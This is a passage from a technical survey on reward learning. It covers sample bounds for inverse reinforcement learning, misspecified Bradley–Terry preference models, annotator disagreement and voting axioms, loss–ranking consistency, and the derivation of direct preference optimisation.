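Zhu and colleagues gave what they describe as the first sample bound for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Assume deterministic transitions and at most $K$ trajectories from any starting state. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{K^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_0^2\,n} + \lambda B^2}\,.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ has the same role here as $W$ has for comparisons. If every starting state has $K$ trajectories, $\Sigma$ is the average of $(f(\tau)-f(\tau'))(f(\tau)-f(\tau'))^\top$ over all pairs of available trajectories, including those nobody took. The curvature constant is $\gamma_0 = e^{-4LB}/2$, where the subscript distinguishes it from the discount factor. In the paper, $L$ bounds the features of a single step, but the proof works only if $L$ bounds the feature total of a whole trajectory.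 With ten steps and $LB=1$ per step, the corrected constant is about $2\times10^{-18}$.

A second bound applies when each demonstration is a single action. It assumes that the person picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(x,a)}$ and that $Q^*$, the long-run value under optimal play, is linear in the features. The bound has the same form as the first, with the number of actions in place of $K$. There are usually far fewer actions than trajectories, but this method estimates $Q^*$, and recovering the reward from $Q^*$ requires the transition probabilities.

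Taken literally, the trajectory bound is useless because its factor of $K^2$ is about $10^{24}$ with only four actions and 20 steps. The factor comes from the part of the proof that bounds the noise in the gradient, where the gradient is written as a sum over all pairs of alternatives and a worst-case bound is applied to the whole collection. Zhu and colleagues suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could improve the dependence on $K$.

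A direct calculation suggests that the factor comes from the proof. At the true weights, the gradient from one demonstration has the same covariance as the features under the model, and this covariance is also the curvature. For large $n$, the covariance of $\hat\theta$ is therefore this matrix's inverse divided by $n$. If all the alternatives are equally good, the matrix is $\Sigma/2$, and the mean squared error in the $\Sigma$ norm is about $2d/n$ for any number of alternatives.

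Demonstrations are not especially informative, though. When all $K$ alternatives are equally good, one demonstration carries as much information about $\theta$ as $2(1-1/K)$ comparisons of random pairs. This equals one comparison when $K=2$ and never exceeds two, even though the demonstrator chose one trajectory over all the others. A demonstration is even less informative when one alternative is much better than the rest, as with lopsided comparisons.

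### Estimating every compatible reward

An expert who never makes mistakes provides no error rates from which to estimate reward differences. One response is to give up on selecting a single reward and estimate the whole set of rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this feasible set for tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and rewards between −1 and 1. A reward belongs to the set exactly when, at every step $h$, it has the form

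$$r_h(x,a) = -g_h(x,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } x\} + V_h(x) - \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(x')], \qquad g_h \ge 0,$$

where $V_h$ is any function of the state that is zero after the last step. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping, and $g_h$ is an arbitrary penalty on the actions the expert avoids. Only the set of actions the expert takes matters, and not how often the expert takes each one.

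To measure error, Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the estimated one. It is at most $\varepsilon$ if every reward in either set lies within $\varepsilon$ of some reward in the other at every state, action and step. The learner may query any state, action and step and observe a random next state. If the transition probabilities can change from step to step, then even when the expert's policy is known, every method that achieves error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ needs, in the worst case, at least of order

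$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta + S\Big)$$

queries. If they stay the same, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$. Querying everything equally often matches both rates up to logarithms. The extra $S$ arises because the guarantee covers all compatible rewards at once, so the learner has to estimate the full distribution over next states.

The lower and upper bounds have very different constants. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the lower bound is about 134,000 queries and the upper bound is tens of billions.

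This rate and the rates for maximum likelihood measure different things. Here the sampling error comes from not knowing the environment. If the transitions and the expert's policy were known exactly, the estimated set of rewards would have no sampling error, but it would still be very large. Maximum likelihood can narrow down the reward further because it assumes that the expert's mistakes follow a particular pattern.

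Restricting the rewards shrinks the feasible set but can make it sensitive to small estimation errors. Suppose one action leads to state $u$ slightly more than half the time and to state $v$ otherwise, another leads to each state half the time, and the expert prefers the first. If rewards depend only on the state, the reward for $u$ must be at least as high as the reward for $v$. An estimate that puts the first action's probability of reaching $u$ slightly below one half reverses this conclusion. If the true rewards are 1 for $u$ and −1 for $v$, the nearest reward in the estimated set is off by 1, however small the error in the probability. Metelli and colleagues give an example of this kind, and similar ones for rewards that must be the same at every step or must leave a minimum gap between optimal and other actions. Without such restrictions, a small bonus for the expert's action offsets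 the error, so the set changes only slightly.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rule out near-ties by assuming that some state-only reward, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, makes the expert's action better than every alternative by at least $\beta$ in every state. Their method selects the state-only reward with the smallest sum of absolute values that keeps the expert's action better than the alternatives by a fixed margin under the estimated transitions. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, on the order of $S^2\log(SA)/\beta^2$ samples are enough for the expert's policy to be, with high probability, optimal under the selected reward and the true transitions. The selected reward may still differ greatly from the true one.

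### When the demonstrator may give any correct answer

A maths question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, and a demonstration shows one of them. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study what can be learned when the demonstrator is always correct but may choose among correct answers in any way. The true reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, and they assume only that it is one of $N$ candidates.

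Maximum likelihood works well under a different assumption, that the demonstrator's policy is one of a small number of candidates. If there are $N_\pi$ candidates and the demonstrator is always correct, the policy that makes the $n$ demonstrations most probable gives a wrong answer with probability at most $6\log(2N_\pi/\delta)/n$. For 1,000 policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.6%. The proof uses the Hellinger distance, as for finite reward classes, and shows that the learned policy copies the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers.

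When only the reward class is small, the analyst has to decide which policies to consider, and Joshi and colleagues show that two natural choices fail. The most cautious choice allows every policy that gives only correct answers under some candidate reward. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one candidate reward only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. If the first candidate is true, every demonstrated answer is 0. A policy that answers 0 on the questions in the data and 1 on all others is still allowed, because its answers are all correct under the second candidate, and it maximises the likelihood because it fits the data perfectly. With 100 demonstrations and 10,000 equally likely questions, it is right at most 1% of the time. The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood, so the failure depends on how the analyst breaks the tie.

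The other choice removes the tie by assigning one policy to each reward, which picks uniformly among the answers that are correct under that reward. Consider a single question and two candidates:

- Under $r_1$, the correct answers are $y^*$ and 99 others, for a total of 100.
- Under $r_2$, the correct answers are $y^*$ and 100 different others, for a total of 101.

Suppose $r_2$ is true and the demonstrator always answers $y^*$. Each demonstration has probability $1/100$ under the first policy and $1/101$ under the second, so maximum likelihood selects $r_1$. The policy for $r_1$ is right only when it gives $y^*$, which is 1% of the time. More data strengthens the evidence for the wrong reward function, and after 1,000 demonstrations the likelihood favours $r_1$ by a factor of about 21,000. A softmax demonstrator model also selects $r_1$, whatever positive number multiplies the rewards,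 because fewer answers tie with $y^*$ under $r_1$.

This failure and the positive results rest on different assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses among good answers. In the models of Ziebart, Zhu and Zeng, the reward fixes the probability of every choice, and two answers with equal reward must be equally likely. Each candidate reward then corresponds to one policy, so a small reward class gives an equally small class of demonstrators that contains the real one. If the demonstrator has habits that the reward doesn't explain, such as always using the same method of proof, the reward no longer determines the policy.

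Joshi and colleagues replace likelihood with a learner that hedges between rewards. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the learner processes the demonstrations one at a time:

1. For each question, give the answer with the largest total weight of candidates under which it is correct.
2. After seeing the demonstration, discard every candidate under which the demonstrated answer is wrong.
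3. Double the weight of every remaining candidate under which the learner's own answer was wrong.

The learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were correct. Step 3 adds the weight of the candidates that accept the demonstrated answer but not the learner's. Step 2 removes at least the weight of those that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstrated one. The learner chose the answer accepted by candidates with the most total weight, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total never rises above $N$. Step 2 never discards the true reward, whose weight doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, so $2^M \le N$.

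For a million candidates, this allows at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling in step 3, the rule is a simple majority vote among the candidates that fit the data, and on some classes of a million candidates it makes at least 499,999 mistakes. In both counterexamples above, the new learner makes no mistakes, because it picks the answer that is correct under both candidates.

To answer new questions, the learner picks one of the $n$ rounds at random and uses the weights from that round. Joshi and colleagues prove that a slightly softened version of the updates gives wrong answers with probability at most

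$$\frac{16\log N + 12\log(2/\delta)}{n}$$

when the questions are independent draws and every demonstration is correct. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, this is 2.7%. The number of possible answers doesn't appear. If the demonstrator is imperfect, with regret at most $\Delta$, the learner's shortfall relative to the demonstrator is of order $\sqrt{\Delta\log N/n} + \log N/n$. An adaptation of a 2007 method by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire would already give $\sqrt{\log N/n}$, so the gain is the faster rate when demonstrations are good.

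The learner returns a policy without identifying the reward or copying the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues show that copying can be impossible even when answering well is trivial. If every answer to every question is correct, any policy is perfect, but the learner can't tell from any amount of data how the demonstrator would answer questions outside it.

So far, the result only addresses how much data is needed. A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate, so its memory and running time grow in proportion to $N$. A reward network with a million 32-bit parameters allows up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. Joshi and colleagues leave open a practical approximation and the extension to rewards with continuous parameters. Until someone finds a practical approximation, developers who train on demonstrations will probably continue to maximise likelihood, which works to the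 extent that their policy class contains a policy close to how their demonstrators write.

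## When the reward class or the choice model is wrong

Most error bounds for maximum likelihood assume that the reward class contains the true reward and that people choose as the model predicts. In practice, the class may be too small, and people disagree and get distracted. The estimate usually still converges as comparisons accumulate, but its limit depends on which pairs people compared.

### The closest reward in the class

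Suppose the first option in a pair truly wins with probability $p$, while a candidate reward predicts $q$. The expected loss on that pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac pq + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the same for every candidate, so only the KL divergence affects which one wins. Pukdee and colleagues average this over the data to decompose the expected loss of a Bradley–Terry fit:

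$$L(r) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{a,b\})}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(a\succ b\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))\big)\Big].$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the member of the reward class whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities in average KL divergence, provided that a single member is closest. The average weights each pair of responses by how often people compare it.

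Pukdee and colleagues checked this with simulated preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward can produce. They built the preferences so that the closest Bradley–Terry reward was known. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did when the model was correct. The error in predicted win rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 to 2.8 when the model was correct.

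They also give a condition for an exact Bradley–Terry representation. Let $P(x,a,b)$ be the probability that the data record $a$ beating $b$ on prompt $x$. A representation exists if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{P(x,a,b)}{P(x,b,a)} = \frac{h(x,a)}{h(x,b)}$$

for every compared pair, and the reward is then $\log h$. This holds whenever the winner and the loser are independent draws from two distributions $p_+(\cdot\mid x)$ and $p_-(\cdot\mid x)$, in which case the reward is $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Conversely, independent draws of this kind can reproduce any Bradley–Terry preferences.

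A developer who generates good answers with one model and bad answers with another automatically meets the independence condition. Writing the good answer by editing the bad one breaks independence, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a warning sign. But meeting the condition does not show that the reward measures what people value. With two generators, the reward is the log-ratio of the probabilities they assign to an answer, regardless of what a reader would prefer.

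The condition also requires the odds to multiply to 1 around every loop of comparisons. The running example has no loop because nobody compares A with C, so the perfect fit of free rewards in that example is not evidence that the model correctly predicts choices between A and C.

### How the mix of comparisons changes the policy

A restricted reward class can fail even when people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and −2, and the class contains rewards $\theta\phi$, where the single feature $\phi$ is 2, 1 and 0 for the three options. A beats B 26.9% of the time, and B beats C 95.3% of the time. As in the earlier one-feature example, $\sigma(\hat\theta)$ converges to the overall share of wins by the option with the larger feature. This share is 61.1% if the two comparisons are equally common and 40.6% if 80% of comparisons are between A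 and B.

| | Half A–B, half B–C | 80% A–B, 20% B–C |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $\hat\theta$ | 0.45 | −0.38 |
| Option the greedy policy picks | A | C |
| Regret | 1 | 3 |
| Average KL divergence | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy on new comparisons of the same mix | 61% | 59% |

The choice switches from A to C when the share of A–B comparisons passes 66%. B is the best option, but no nonzero $\theta$ ranks it first, because its feature value lies between those of A and C.

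More data from the same mix does not help. With ten comparisons, eight of them between A and B, there is a 13% chance that $\hat\theta$ is positive and the policy picks A. With 100 comparisons the chance is about 1%, so the policy almost always picks the worst option. The usual diagnostics would not reveal the problem, since the second mix has the lower KL divergence and nearly the same accuracy. Adding $\phi^2$ as a second feature fixes the problem. The class then contains the true reward, with weights 5 and −2, and the limit is the same for every mix that includes both pairs.

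If the choice model is wrong, even unconstrained rewards can rank options in the wrong order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies judges whose limited attention distorts their choices. When choices are only weakly informative, the Bradley–Terry fit approaches a least-squares projection of the judges' log-odds onto the log-odds that some reward could produce, weighting each pair by its share of the comparisons. In the paper's three-option example, the fit ranks B above A although A is best. This can happen if A wins 55% of the time against both B and C, while B beats C 73% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, B gets the higher reward because it has the higher average win rate.

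One response is to choose the target before estimating it. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define ranking scores directly as functions of the true preference probabilities. The scores include average win rates and a Bradley–Terry projection that weights every pair equally. They remain meaningful when the Bradley–Terry model is false and do not depend on how often people compared each pair, although every pair needs some chance of being compared. The analyst still has to choose a score, and different scores can rank different options first.

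### People who disagree

A developer who pools comparisons from many people fits one reward function to all of them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they received. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared and each response has its own freely fitted reward, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

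When people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by win rate. This follows from the gradient condition, which makes each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. The expected number for option $a$ is proportional to $\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)$, which is larger for options with higher rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, matters a lot to some users and slightly annoys the rest. Suppose 20% of users gain 10 from seeing it, 80% lose 1, and all report their preferences without error. Showing the information has an average benefit of $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$, but users prefer it in only 20% of comparisons, so its estimated reward is 1.39 lower than that of leaving it out.

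If the low-income students gained 2 instead of 10, the average benefit would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. No method that uses only these comparisons can choose correctly in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that the fitted reward can rank options differently from average utility even when, for every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average. The two rankings match if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every option.

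Another of their formulas shows how pooling treats strong preferences. An option's Borda count is the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking, so someone who cares a great deal counts no more than someone with the same ranking who barely cares. This hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, so it is not always a defect. Borda count also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

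Adding a near-copy of a response can also change which response gets the highest reward. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, so that A gets the higher reward. Now add B′, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below it. A still wins 55% of the time against each of the others, but B wins 45% of the time against A and 100% against B′. B's average is 72.5%, so it now gets the highest reward. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss meets a formal requirement for robustness to such near-copies.

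### Unanimous preferences and linear rewards

Borda count at least respects unanimity, because an option that everybody prefers to another also has the higher average win rate. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this can fail when rewards must be linear in features. They test two requirements from the theory of voting:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, the fitted reward ranks $a$ above $b$.
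- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and a linear reward can produce it, the fitted reward produces that ranking.

Every method that fits a linear reward by minimising a nondegenerate, convex, nondecreasing loss of the reward difference violates both requirements on some set of preferences. This includes the Bradley–Terry model, even when every voter gives a complete ranking that a linear reward could produce.

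The proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. The table shows one version, with the rewards that a Bradley–Terry fit assigns when every pair is compared equally often.

| Response | Features | Rank given by 70% of voters | Rank given by 30% of voters | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 1.15 |
| $a'$ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 1.09 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.61 |
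| $b'$ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.56 |
| $c'$ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.05 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Everyone ranks $c'$ above $c$, but the fitted weights, about 0.53 and 0.08, put $c$ above $c'$. Ranking $c'$ first would require the second weight to be at least twice the first, which would fit the comparisons among the other responses much worse. Since $c$ and $c'$ have nearly the same features, getting their order wrong adds little to the loss. (The paper gives (1, 1) as weights that produce the majority's ranking, but these would also put $c$ above $c'$. Weights of (1, 4) work here, so the theorem stands.)

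The loss of true reward may be small in such cases, since the misranked responses have nearly equal fitted rewards. But the rankings do not show how much the voters care about the difference between $c'$ and $c$, and a difference that matters to everyone may barely change the feature vector.

Applying the loss to majority verdicts instead of individual votes restores majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear method that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality. They propose a rule that satisfies both requirements. It scores each response by how many others it beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it places the highest-scoring remaining response that keeps the ranking consistent with some linear reward that also respects every unanimous preference. Ranking $m$ responses this way requires solving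 on the order of $m^2$ linear programs.

The rule needs to know the majority's preference on every pair and which preferences are unanimous, and a sparse dataset contains neither. In October 2026, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* proposed an algorithm that accepts partial preferences and majority cycles, and reported fewer violations of both requirements than a linear Bradley–Terry fit on synthetic and real data. Making the algorithm efficient for large numbers of responses remains an open problem.

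### Recovering the differences between people

Suppose half of a population ranks A, B, C in that order and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent and answered at random. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses a similar construction in its proofs, in which a randomly drawn ranking determines each comparison.

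Full rankings distinguish the two populations because B is always in the middle in the first and equally likely to take any position in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden annotator types requires rankings of three or more responses. In this example, however, recording which annotator gave each answer may reveal the disagreement without any rankings. Anyone in the first population who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second only half do.

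Some disagreement between annotators does not come from different values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that an annotator who finds two answers equal or incomparable must still pick one if the form offers only two choices. No estimator can separate these forced choices from stable differences between people using anonymous binary data alone. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some people have no preference at all and answer only because they were asked. They tend to give different answers when asked again, so repeating questions can identify them, and the paper suggests excluding their answers or giving them less weight.

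Statistical models of annotators recover different things depending on their assumptions. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) fits a mixture model to rankings and ratings and estimates the number of groups along with each group's preferences. For one review panel, it found a dominant group and a single outlier whose opinions might otherwise have swayed the decision. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes, as Liu, Lu and Sun do, that all annotators share the same true scores but differ in reliability. It gives each annotator a positive precision that multiplies the score differences, and it estimates these precisions together with the scores.

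Ignoring differences in annotators' precision distorts the spacing of the scores. Suppose half the judgements come from annotators with precision 1 and half from annotators with precision 3, under a logistic link. The pooled log-odds for true differences of 1 and 2 are then 1.67 and 2.74, so the second difference appears about 1.6 times as large as the first instead of twice as large. Xie and colleagues prove that modelling the precisions gives more efficient estimates when precision varies between annotators.

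The report's model is a poor choice when people want different things. If a minority consistently prefers the opposite of the consensus, maximizing the likelihood pushes the minority's estimated precision towards zero, and their votes stop counting. In the Pell Grant example, the method would treat the low-income students as careless annotators. The report addresses a different kind of task, such as estimating workload, where it makes sense to assume one true score.

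Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect hidden context without modelling individuals. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the comparisons are labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness data alone, 77% after training on the harmlessness data alone, and only 53% after training on both.

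They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. Another version of the distributional model did so 32.1% of the time when they compared average scores and 13.4% of the time when they compared the lowest 1% of each response's distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from penalising responses with uncertain scores. One weakness of the method is that it treats the two scores in a comparison as independent draws, although the same person with the same instructions judges both responses.

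### Low loss and wrong rankings

Misspecification also affects how much a low training loss implies about ranking accuracy. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask for a function $\Gamma$ that satisfies

$$\text{excess ranking error} \le \Gamma(\text{excess loss})$$

for every candidate reward and every distribution of comparisons. Excess means the amount above the best value in the class. The full inequality also has correction terms, which are zero in the proof below. They prove that if $\Gamma$ is nondecreasing and continuous at zero, then $\Gamma(t)\ge1$ for all $t\ge0$. An error rate can never exceed 1, so such a bound carries no information. The theorem makes three assumptions about the class:

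- For any pair, some candidate ranks it correctly, whichever response people prefer.
- The class contains the reward that is zero everywhere.
- For every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a pair of responses whose reward difference is smaller than $\varepsilon$ under every candidate.

Mohri and Zhong call the last property equicontinuity. The usual definition requires every input to have a neighbourhood where all candidates vary by less than $\varepsilon$, whereas theirs requires only one suitable pair.

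To prove the theorem, take such a pair and suppose that people always prefer the second response. Some candidate ranks the pair correctly, so the best ranking error is 0. The zero reward gives a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as a preference for the first response, so its ranking error is 1. With the logistic loss $\Phi(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's, the zero reward has loss $\Phi(0)$. No candidate can do better than $\Phi(\varepsilon)$. The required bound therefore implies

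$$1 \le \Gamma\big(\Phi(0)-\Phi(\varepsilon)\big).$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the right side tends to $\Gamma(0)$, so $\Gamma(0)\ge1$. Since $\Gamma$ never decreases, $\Gamma\ge1$ everywhere. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the excess loss is 0.005 and the ranking error is 100%. Counting ties as half an error would lower the constant from 1 to $\frac12$ without changing the conclusion.

The proof is correct, but it shows less than the paper's claim that minimising the loss gives no assurance about ranking in neural networks. The bad distribution puts all its weight on a pair that every candidate scores almost equally, while people prefer one response every single time. No Bradley–Terry reward in the class could produce such answers. If the model is correct and the class contains the true reward, the excess loss is the average KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in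 probability by KL divergence, gives

$$\text{excess ranking error} \le \sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}}.$$

An excess loss of 0.005 then implies an excess ranking error of at most 10%, whatever the size of the class. Mohri and Zhong prove the related result that one of their correction terms vanishes under these two assumptions. Ranking error also doesn't measure how much reward a mistake loses. If the true reward is in the class, misranking the pair in the counterexample loses less than $\varepsilon$.

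The assumptions about the class are more restrictive than they look. If a developer can multiply any candidate by an arbitrarily large constant, as with a network whose last layer has no weight limit, any nonzero reward difference can grow without bound, and the equicontinuity assumption fails. It also fails when there are finitely many prompts and responses, because it would require one of the pairs to have zero difference under every candidate, and no candidate could then rank that pair either way. For finite data that the class can rank perfectly, Mohri and Zhong show that the ordinary logistic loss is consistent. A misranked pair adds at least $\log2$ times its frequency to the average loss, so driving the loss to zero eliminates every error.

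Their remedy is to require a margin $m>0$ by replacing $\Phi(u)$ with $\Phi(u-m)$. A misranked pair has $u\le0$, so its shifted loss is at least $\Phi(-m)$. This gives the bound

$$\text{excess ranking error} \le \frac{\text{excess shifted loss}}{\Phi(-m)} + \mathcal{A}_m,$$

again up to correction terms. $\mathcal{A}_m$ is the lowest achievable shifted loss divided by $\Phi(-m)$, minus the lowest achievable ranking error, with both minima taken pair by pair and averaged. It measures how far the class falls short of the margin.

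Adding a margin $m$ does not solve the problem in the counterexample. With $m=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\mathcal{A}_m$ is at least 0.994, so the bound remains almost useless. For the logistic loss, the same inequality holds with $m=0$, so the theorem does not show that a margin is necessary. The margin also changes the estimate, which is no longer the maximum-likelihood estimate under the Bradley–Terry model. For a response that wins 70% of the time, the ordinary loss gives a reward difference of 0.85, whereas the shifted loss with $m=1$ gives 1.43.

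Mohri and Zhong then make the margin proportional to how different the two responses are in meaning, so the method requires less separation between responses that mean nearly the same thing. They apply this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the logistic loss to train a policy without a separate reward model, and call the result SA-DPO. Their guarantee for variable margins divides each pair's loss by $\Phi$ evaluated at the negative of that pair's margin, but the training objective omits this weight, so the guarantee does not cover the objective as written.

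They trained Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset and compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses a fixed margin. The table shows ranking accuracy on test pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

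In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, PairRM, a model that compares answers, ranked SA-DPO's answers above DPO's 58.5% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from an even split takes about 130 independent comparisons, and the test did not measure human readers' preferences.

The experiments suggest that margins can help, but not for the reason Mohri and Zhong give. They trained DPO and SA-DPO on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses and attribute DPO's higher final loss to a margin that is too strict for synonyms. But ordinary DPO has no margin, and SA-DPO separated the synonyms more widely, with a final average reward difference of about 6.3, compared with 1.7 for DPO.

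### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning depends even more on the assumed behaviour, because the analyst must model how a person plans as well as how they compare options. Skalse and Abate study how much error in this model the method can tolerate. Suppose a person turns rewards into behaviour by a rule $g$, but the analyst assumes a different rule $f$. With unlimited data, the analyst looks for a reward $\hat r$ such that $f(\hat r)=g(r^*)$. The mistake is harmless if every such $\hat r$ ranks policies in the same order as $r^*$. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the mistake to be harmless under the standard models of optimal and noisily optimal behaviour.

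Assuming the wrong noise level for a noisily rational demonstrator is harmless in this sense, because it only rescales the reward. Assuming the wrong discount factor can do much more damage. In the three-state example, where the true weight is 5, a discount factor of 0.5 makes the route through Middle worth 3.5 and the direct route worth 4. A person who chooses between them with logistic noise takes the direct route 62% of the time.

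If an analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the feature difference is 0.3 in favour of Middle, as calculated earlier. People tend to avoid that route, so the fitted weight must satisfy $0.3\,\theta=-0.5$, which gives an estimate of −1.67 instead of 5. The model reproduces the observed choices exactly but reverses the sign of every reward. It predicts that the person would rather receive nothing than take either route, and this error can't be detected from how well the model fits the demonstrations.

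Skalse and Abate note that people differ from the standard models in how they discount the future and how they respond to risk. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so their impatience is greatest for short delays, while most methods assume a constant discount factor. People are also often sensitive to risk, while most methods assume they are not. Researchers have built versions of inverse reinforcement learning for each of these behaviours.

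An error about which options were available can be just as serious. If a driver never takes the motorway because it is closed, an analyst who thinks it is open will infer that the driver dislikes motorways, and more demonstrations will strengthen that inference. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic.

Small errors can also greatly change the size of the estimated reward. Under the logistic model, a person with a reward difference of 13.8 between two actions picks the worse one about once in a million decisions. If the person's hand also slips once in a thousand decisions, the estimated difference falls to about 6.9. The estimate still ranks the two actions correctly, but it halves the difference between them, which matters when a planner has to weigh that difference against other rewards.

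Chan and colleagues, whose experiments Skalse and Abate summarise, simulated several biases from the psychological literature. They found that a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrank as the model became more accurate. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data in a separate step before inferring the reward, but had substantial practical difficulties. Learning the model and the reward from the same demonstrations again allows the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described, so the analyst needs some outside knowledge of how the person makes mistakes.

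## Direct preference optimisation as a restriction on rewards

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method as a replacement for the two stages of RLHF, reward fitting and reinforcement learning. A developer who uses DPO never writes down a reward class, but the choice of policy class fixes one. Because there is no separate reward model to inspect, the developer may not notice if that reward class is too small.

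### From the penalised objective to a loss on policies

For a single prompt, the value of a policy $\pi$ under a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[r(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big] = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r), \qquad \pi_r(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The divergence is zero only at $\pi = \pi_r$, which confirms the earlier formula for the best policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own best policy:

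$$r(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Putting a candidate policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi_r$ gives the DPO loss,

$$L(\pi) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(r_\pi(x_i,w_i) - r_\pi(x_i,l_i)\big), \qquad r_\pi(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)},$$

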